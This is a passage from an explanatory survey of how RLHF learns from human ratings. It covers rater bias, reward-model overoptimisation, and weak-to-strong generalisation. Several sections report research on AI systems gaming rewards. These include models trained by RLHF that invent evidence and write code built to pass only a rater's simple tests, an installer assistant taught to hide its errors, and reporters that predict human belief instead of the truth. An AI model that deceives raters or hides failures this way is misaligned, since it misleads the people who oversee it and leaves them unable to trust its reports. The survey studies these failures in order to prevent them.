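| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists or bold text | +19% |
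| LMArena | refuses the request | −31% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7% |

The first row conflicts with Ouyang and colleagues' suspicion that InstructGPT's raters favoured hedging. A developer therefore can't assume that one group of raters shares another's habits. Combining datasets, a common practice, may also train a model on contradictory lessons about, for example, when to refuse.

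Developers who find an unintended lesson in the ratings can relabel the examples that teach it. Movva and colleagues did this for LMArena examples in which a dislike of refusals had led raters to prefer harmful answers. The change raised safety results on the RewardBench 2 test by 37%, with no loss in general performance.

A major limitation of the method is that the numbers representing an answer's meaning are unlikely to reflect whether the answer is correct. The researchers therefore left out mathematics, coding and other questions with objective answers. The method can show that raters like a confident tone, but not that the confident answers were wrong. It also finds only correlations, so it can't prove that a feature caused the raters' choices, though a reward model can learn the feature either way.

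*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a set of comparisons into written principles that a person can check for bias. *SteerRM* (2026) compares a reward model's internal activity on the same content with and without Markdown, to locate the features that respond to formatting and reduce formatting bias.

Wojtowicz and colleagues model personal preferences using named dimensions, which for chatbot answers included conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. A developer could also use these dimensions to audit ratings, by comparing them with what raters were supposed to reward.

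The experiments also show why people's approval of such descriptions needs checking. One group of participants could keep or delete each inference the method drew from their film choices. This editing did not make the method's predictions of their later choices more accurate, but the participants clearly preferred the resulting description of their taste.

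## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned score?

A reward model can be right about nearly every pair of answers and still be a poor target for training. Suppose it ranks answers correctly except for one in a hundred, which it scores far above all the good ones. Only 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the model does very well when tested on them. But if a program draws 64 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 47% chance that it keeps an overrated answer. With 1,000 answers, it is almost certain to keep one.

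A reward model's average accuracy describes how well it judges typical answers, but optimisation looks for unusual ones. An answer can get a very high score because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search finds more of both. Real reward models also make mistakes more often than this invented one. Even the best in Nikulkov's tests misranked about one pair in 15.

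Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where the true quality of answers begins to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Best-of-n sampling

The program in the example uses best-of-n sampling, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. It leaves the language model's parameters alone, but the answers it keeps still follow a new distribution, and the KL divergence from the original one has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. The best of $n$ samples lands at $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single random sample, so

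$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log(nu^{n-1})\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=64$ this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, 1.44 bits). The divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so it reaches only 10 nats at $n=60{,}000$.

### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would require people to judge a great many answers at every stage of optimisation, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000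 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Results from single prompts are noisy, though. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it slightly above "A sponge", so the gold model's scores for riddle answers are imperfect too.

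### The two curves

The averages over many prompts follow simple curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the initial policy's average, was

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality grows and $\beta$ how fast the proxy's errors eat into the growth. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, which means $\alpha-2\beta d=0$ for best of n and $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d=0$ for reinforcement learning:

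| | Best of n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(In one caption, Gao and colleagues give $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, best-of-n sampling would go like this:

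| Answers sampled | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The top of the curve is flat, so a developer who stops somewhat early loses little.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails near the start of training. KL distances aren't comparable across methods, because PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, and reinforcement learning reaches the higher peak.

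Random error alone would not produce these peaks. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true score would rise half as much as the proxy's and never fall, however far optimisation went. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy learned from, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

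### Larger reward models and more ratings

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while $\beta$ fell smoothly. For best of n, both constants changed smoothly with size. Halving $\beta$ at a fixed $\alpha$ doubles both the height of the best-of-n peak and the distance at which it occurs.

More ratings also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as much new data raised it substantially.

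The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the smaller one and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That comparison covers only two sizes, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence from other settings that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, ending with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

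Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the experiment with newer models to measure how much extra ratings help. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. This peak grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

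Growth of this kind is very slow. By their formula, after going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a developer would need about 1.2 billion to get the same gain again. A plain logarithm, which fits the results for the smallest proxy almost as well, gives 150 million. Both figures lie far outside the data, but they suggest that buying more ratings of the same kind would be a difficult way to fix overoptimisation.

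Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model in which true scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit, because the ratings contain no more information about which answers are best. One suggestion is to let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

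### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human ones. As the constraint loosened, the models' win rates rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well.

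The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. With a loose constraint, even 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not stop the decline, so length was not the only feature training exploited. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the model on answers that nobody compared.

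### Why a KL penalty may not protect

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. An error $X$ has a heavy tail if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially, meaning that $e^{tx}P(X>x)$ grows without limit for every $t>0$.

A policy could raise its average reward by at least one point purely through errors in the learned score, either by giving answers with an error above 10 a tenth of the time or by giving answers with an error above 1,000 a thousandth of the time. The table compares how far the policy must move from the reference model in each case, when the reference model produces an error above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ (a heavy tail) and with probability $e^{-x}$ (a light tail).

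| Error above | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the errors get more extreme. In the last row, 999 answers in 1,000 are as good or bad as before, and the rest barely increase the penalty. The average reward has gone up by a point or more with no improvement in quality. With a light tail, the policy can't get this gain with so small a penalty.

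The proof shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that PPO would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They searched for strings of tokens with extreme rewards, but the highest-scoring strings they found were so improbable that using them for 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and future reward models may behave differently.

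Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of quality, and that the features the proxy overrated made answers worse.

### What the remedies achieve

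Stopping early is the easiest remedy, and a KL penalty may have the same effect. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty to PPO, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same, and training settled at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early can keep a policy near the peak gold score, but it doesn't raise that peak. It also requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, which doesn't show when the peak has passed.

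Fresh ratings of the current policy's answers deal with the cause more directly. In the opening example, raters who see random answers meet an overrated one only once in a hundred times. If they see the winners of best-of-64 sampling, they meet one almost half the time and can mark it down. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by calculation. If a developer covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

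$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and distances add up, four rounds would give 2.4 times the score of a single round at the distance where the single round peaks. However, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues later found that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

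A developer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and trust a high score only if they agree. This removes errors that one model makes by chance, but not errors that all of them learned from the same ratings, such as scoring long answers too highly. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

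Choosing ratings more carefully has brought clearer progress, at least on tests of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated. People checked the quality of the pairs, and language models extended the checks to the full set under human guidance. A 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

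### How far benchmarks can be trusted

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of those benchmarks, built to be harder than the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that won each one 90% of the time would get the whole item right only 73% of the time. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

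The best model in their results, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1%. The earlier Skywork model of the same size and family averaged 73.1%, so most of the improvement presumably came from the data. But the newer model picked the right answer only 66% of the time when checking whether a precise instruction had been followed, such as avoiding the letter u, and an optimiser could exploit errors that common.

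Malik and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models work in use. For best-of-16 sampling, benchmark scores across 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tests. The benchmark was a weak guide for PPO. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, and those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some higher-scoring reward models produced worse policies because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

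Best-of-16 sampling chooses among ordinary answers from the original model and moves only 1.8 nats away from it. PPO can move much further and produce answers unlike any in a fixed test. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers who use PPO to apply the top-ranked reward model's training recipe to a model from the same lineage as their policy, rather than download the top-ranked model itself.

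## What happens when people cannot judge the answer?

A rating records how good an answer looked to the rater. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall during optimisation because they had a gold score to compare with the reward model's score. Ordinary training has no gold score, only the raters' judgements, so even a reward model that predicted every rating perfectly would still reward answers for looking right to the raters.

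When a model is asked for a sentence that uses the word "serendipity", an answer that looks right to a rater almost always is right. But a long program, or a claim about a report that the rater has no time to read, can look right and still be wrong. Sycophancy depends on raters favoring what they like to hear, but this problem arises even if raters want only correct answers.

### Approval without accuracy

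Researchers need tasks that people find hard to check but that have known answers in order to compare approval with correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

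Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for code, so they ran a pilot to see how people check it. Participants mostly wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

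They then hired people to judge the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
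|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first row, the readers ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-way choices, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

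Carelessness doesn't explain the result, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Nor do a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors than before, depending on the task and reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

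The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more plausible and the arguments more consistent, whereas the earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its "statement and statistics", which included statistics the model had made up. After training, the programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which pushed the students towards testing the code instead of reading it. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of them.

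The programming result is partly due to the design, because the model was trained to pass simple tests and the evaluators relied on simple tests. It shows what happens when the reward resembles a rater's checks, but does not show that a learned reward model would have had the same effect. The reading result with Chatbot Arena votes is more informative, because those voters were comparing ordinary chatbot answers and had no connection to the task. All these results come from small models released in 2023 and from people working under time pressure, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems or about experts who take their time.

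### When raters see only part of the work

More time doesn't help with things a rater can't see. Someone using a chatbot that searches the web sees the answer but not the pages behind it, and can still press the thumbs-up button. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does with feedback of this kind. The rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and considers the events $s$ that could have produced it. If $G(s)$ is the true value of those events and $B(s\mid o)$ the probability the rater gives them, the log looks as if it is worth

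$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns this apparent value, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximise it.

One of their examples, simplified here with invented numbers, is an assistant that installs software. A successful installation is worth 6 points and shows up in the log, but half of all attempts fail. A failure is worth −4 points if the error message appears in the log, and −5 if the assistant suppresses the message, since the user then has a broken program and no warning. Doing nothing is worth 0. A hidden failure and doing nothing both leave the log empty. The rater thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, and so values an empty log at −1.

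| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs, leaving errors visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs, hiding errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | −1.0 |

RLHF would teach the assistant to hide its errors. Leaving them visible would score higher only if the rater thought the chance of a concealed failure was above 80%.

A rater's suspicion can also lead RLHF to train the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation always works but leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant adds a long report that the user would rather not read. The quiet installation is worth 6, the one with a report is worth 5, and doing nothing is worth 0. A rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the assistant did nothing will value it at 3, so RLHF trains the assistant to write the report. A rater who is more than five-sixths sure that an empty log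 means a successful installation will prefer the empty log, but the assistant can also produce one by doing nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second, in which the model gives up real value to make a good impression, overjustification. They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, provided the same events always look the same to the rater. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates it. Then its apparent value is

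$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-$$

If a policy looks better than the best one but is actually worse, its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so $E^+-E^-$ must be larger. That requires more overestimation ($E^+$) or less underestimation ($E^-$). The same reasoning applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believe could build those beliefs into the training. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action, training with this correction led to the right one three times, though one of those was luck. The correction can't always work, because some ratings don't contain the missing information. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the developer can't learn from any number of ratings how much the user minds the suppression. Real raters' beliefs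 are also hard to write down and differ from person to person.

### A close call or a hidden difference

Even a rater with everything in view can overlook what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that raters may split evenly over two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better and few people notice. One of two medical answers might contain a dangerous dose that most readers skim past. Xing extends the Bradley-Terry model to include attention:

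$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=\eta+\beta\,(R_A-R_B)$$

$R$ is the quality a rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ measures how much the rating of this particular pair reflects the difference in quality, and $\eta$ is a bias towards one answer for reasons such as its format or position. A standard reward model assumes that $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is the same for every pair, so it treats an unnoticed difference as a tie.

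Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most raters choose correctly on every pair. At one setting of his formula, the figures are these:

| Pair | Difference in quality | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% |

This could happen if raters notice a wrong date in C when they compare it with B, which gives the right date, but miss it when they compare C with A, which gives no date. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these percentages gives B 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, so the reward model ranks B first. This follows from the Borda rule described earlier, since B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%. Unlike the raters in the earlier example, these raters all want the same thing, and the majority is right in every comparison.

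Collecting more labels doesn't correct the ranking, and it is an inefficient way to make up for raters' inattention. As $\beta$ falls, the information in a label falls with its square. By Xing's bound, it takes at least 4 labels to find out which of two answers is better when $\beta$ is 1, and at least 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1, assuming a quality difference of 1 and a 5% risk of error. If nobody notices the difference, each label is a coin toss, with 1 full bit of entropy but no information about quality.

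Xing looked for traces of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes between 32 models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log odds around any loop of models (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero, apart from noise. The part of the votes that no set of scores can fit was 4.2% of the total, compared with 2.5% expected from noise alone. The excess is statistically clear but small. Uneven attention would produce it, but so would pooling voters with different tastes and prompts, as Xing acknowledges.

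He suggests recording how long raters take. In an older experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer. Their response times gave some indication of this, averaging 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 for the largest differences. Response times could therefore help identify near-ties, but the differences between the bars were all visible, and a rater who never suspects the dangerous dose may also decide quickly.

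### Reporting the truth or predicting belief

A developer might train a model only on questions that people can judge reliably, hoping that it stays honest on the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this may fail even if every label is correct. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. To do that well, it must represent what happens in the room, including any tampering with the camera. The developer adds a second part, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train the reporter on scenes they fully understand.

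Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator describes what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

| Scene | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond is there | Diamond is there | Diamond is there |
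| A thief takes it in full view | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone | Diamond is gone |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | Diamond is gone | Diamond is there | None, because people can't tell |

Since the two agree on every labelled scene, they have the same loss, and the data gives no reason to prefer the first. If some labels are wrong, the second has the lower loss, because a model that predicts people's beliefs also predicts their errors. The same problem arises with text answers, where "say what is true" and "say what raters believe" fit the ratings equally well wherever the raters are right.

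The argument shows only that training could produce the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translation is the more natural solution, since the predictor already represents what is happening in the scene. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and a human simulator could be simpler than a translator if the predictor's internal state is hard to put into human terms.

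It is hard to design a penalty that rules out the wrong kind of reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore that state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then describes that situation. Its answers vary with the state but are no more truthful.

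More recently, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposed training a model on labels from evaluators of differing reliability while telling it how reliable each evaluator is, then asking it at deployment to answer for an ideal evaluator. The proposal relies on evidence that models often represent whether their own answers are right. However, the training data contains no labels from an ideal evaluator. The model could learn that a better evaluator is a person who checks more carefully, and still predict that person's mistakes.

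If people could read the truth from a model's internal activity, they would not need the model to report it honestly. Wen and colleagues tried one such method, which had identified bad programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on their own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of the reward.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

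There is a more hopeful possibility. If the strong model already has the concept that raters are trying to teach, flawed labels may be enough to point it out, much as thirty dialogues were enough to bring out LIMA's ability to converse. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human rater. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

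$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels is right 90% of the time, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half of the gap, and one that imitated the teacher perfectly would have recovered none of it.

Student models almost always outperformed the weaker models that taught them. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or applying common sense, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, whereas pure imitation would have led them to copy more.

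Burns and colleagues improved the results further by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, it worked better to train a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, so that no student had to learn from a much smaller teacher.

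The results were poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Using a series of intermediate models did not help on this task. Overfitting was part of the problem. When the student was far stronger than its teacher, its accuracy rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered only about 5 percentage points more of the gap, and finding that point requires the correct labels.

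How well the model already represents a concept probably matters as well. A pretrained model has seen positive and negative sentiment many millions of times, so a few rough labels can identify it. What one company's raters prefer mixes accuracy with length, tone and the wording of the instructions, and the model is less likely to represent that mixture as a single concept. Burns and colleagues got their best results on predicting preferences by training the model further without labels to improve its representations, which fits this explanation. The "correct" labels in this task were also human preferences, so a student that closed the gap completely would predict raters' choices very well, even when those choices were wrong.

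Burns and colleagues list two reasons why their setup may be easier than the real problem. First, today's strong models have little experience of imitating small models, but future ones will probably represent human judgement in detail, which would make the human simulator easier to learn. Second, the pretraining data contains a great deal of human-level work on these tasks, which made the skill easy to elicit, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a model to learn from.

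Later theory supports a cautious reading. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and finds that the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective. The teacher needs to be fairly accurate, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long. This advice is useful when a teacher is somewhat unreliable, but it helps little when raters are confidently wrong, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often were.

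### Help from other models

Models could also help raters notice what they would otherwise miss. In one approach, a model writes a critique that points to possible errors in an answer, and the rater checks them. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them, which should favour the truth if a false argument is easier to expose than to defend. In Xing's terms, such help is useful to the extent that it raises $\beta$ on the comparisons that matter.

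Wen and colleagues cite encouraging early reports from 2024 that model-written critiques help people catch bugs in model-written code (McAleese and colleagues) and that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers (Khan and colleagues). But Wen and colleagues add that most such work, except for Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques, had not tested the methods on subtle, misleading errors. A method that helps people catch ordinary bugs may miss those that remain after a model has been trained to pass a rater's checks.

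Critiques can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a rater working alone approves 48 of 100 wrong programs, about the rate among the students after training. A critic finds a real fault in 80 of the wrong programs but also reports a nonexistent fault in 30 of 100 correct ones. (The critic's figures are invented.) If the rater believes every critique and otherwise judges as before, approvals of wrong programs fall from 48 to about 10, but the rater now rejects 30 correct programs because of nonexistent faults. To catch the wrong programs without rejecting these correct ones, the rater has to tell real faults from plausible false ones, which is the original difficulty on a smaller scale. This may be much easier, since checking one line of code takes less effort than checking a program.

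### Persuasive advisers

Whether raters can make that distinction depends partly on how persuasive the help is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about UK policy. The 56 strongest human opponents were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment with real money, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers.

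The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the speaker had made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

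These participants were discussing policies on which reasonable people disagree, not rating answers. Nobody paid them to find errors, and the AI systems were instructed to persuade them. A rater who is looking for mistakes should do better. But the models that Wen and colleagues trained had no such instructions and still became more convincing to people who were paid for correct verdicts. Training a critic on whether raters accept its critiques would put the same pressure on it to convince people.

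In a debate, an equally capable opponent can attack a false claim, a defence that is missing when people rely on a single adviser. But if people are persuaded by the number of claims, both sides gain by making more than the judge can check. The effects of persuasion fade, from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with an AI system to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. This fading doesn't protect training data, because raters record their verdicts straight away.

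The AI systems did lose their advantage when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Under these limits, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Developers could limit critiques and debates in the same way, but this would help raters only if it made false claims lose more of their persuasive force than true ones.

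## Can people pass on more than a choice between two answers?

A rater who spots one false sentence in an otherwise good answer can rate the whole answer lower, but the label won't show which sentence was false. Researchers have tried several ways to record more of what raters notice. Reinforcement learning still needs a number, so each method also needs a step that turns marks or words into a score.

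### Marking the faulty sentence

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had workers mark faults in answers to factual questions, with passages to check the answers against. The workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and noted whether the whole answer left anything out. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. The policy then received its reward piece by piece, and at token $t$ it was

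$$r_t=\sum_k w_k R_k-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

The sum covers only the reward models whose phrase, sentence or answer ends at that token. For the first two kinds of fault, $R_k$ is 1 if the reward model finds no fault and −1 if it finds one. The researchers chose the weights $w_k$, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. Their illustration is an answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes:

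| Part of the answer | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that water takes longer to boil there | +0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Explains that its boiling point is lower there | +0.3 | +0.5 | |
| Whole answer | | | +0.3 |

An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer one number, −0.35 in the illustration. It would then take training on many other answers to identify the first sentence as the problem.

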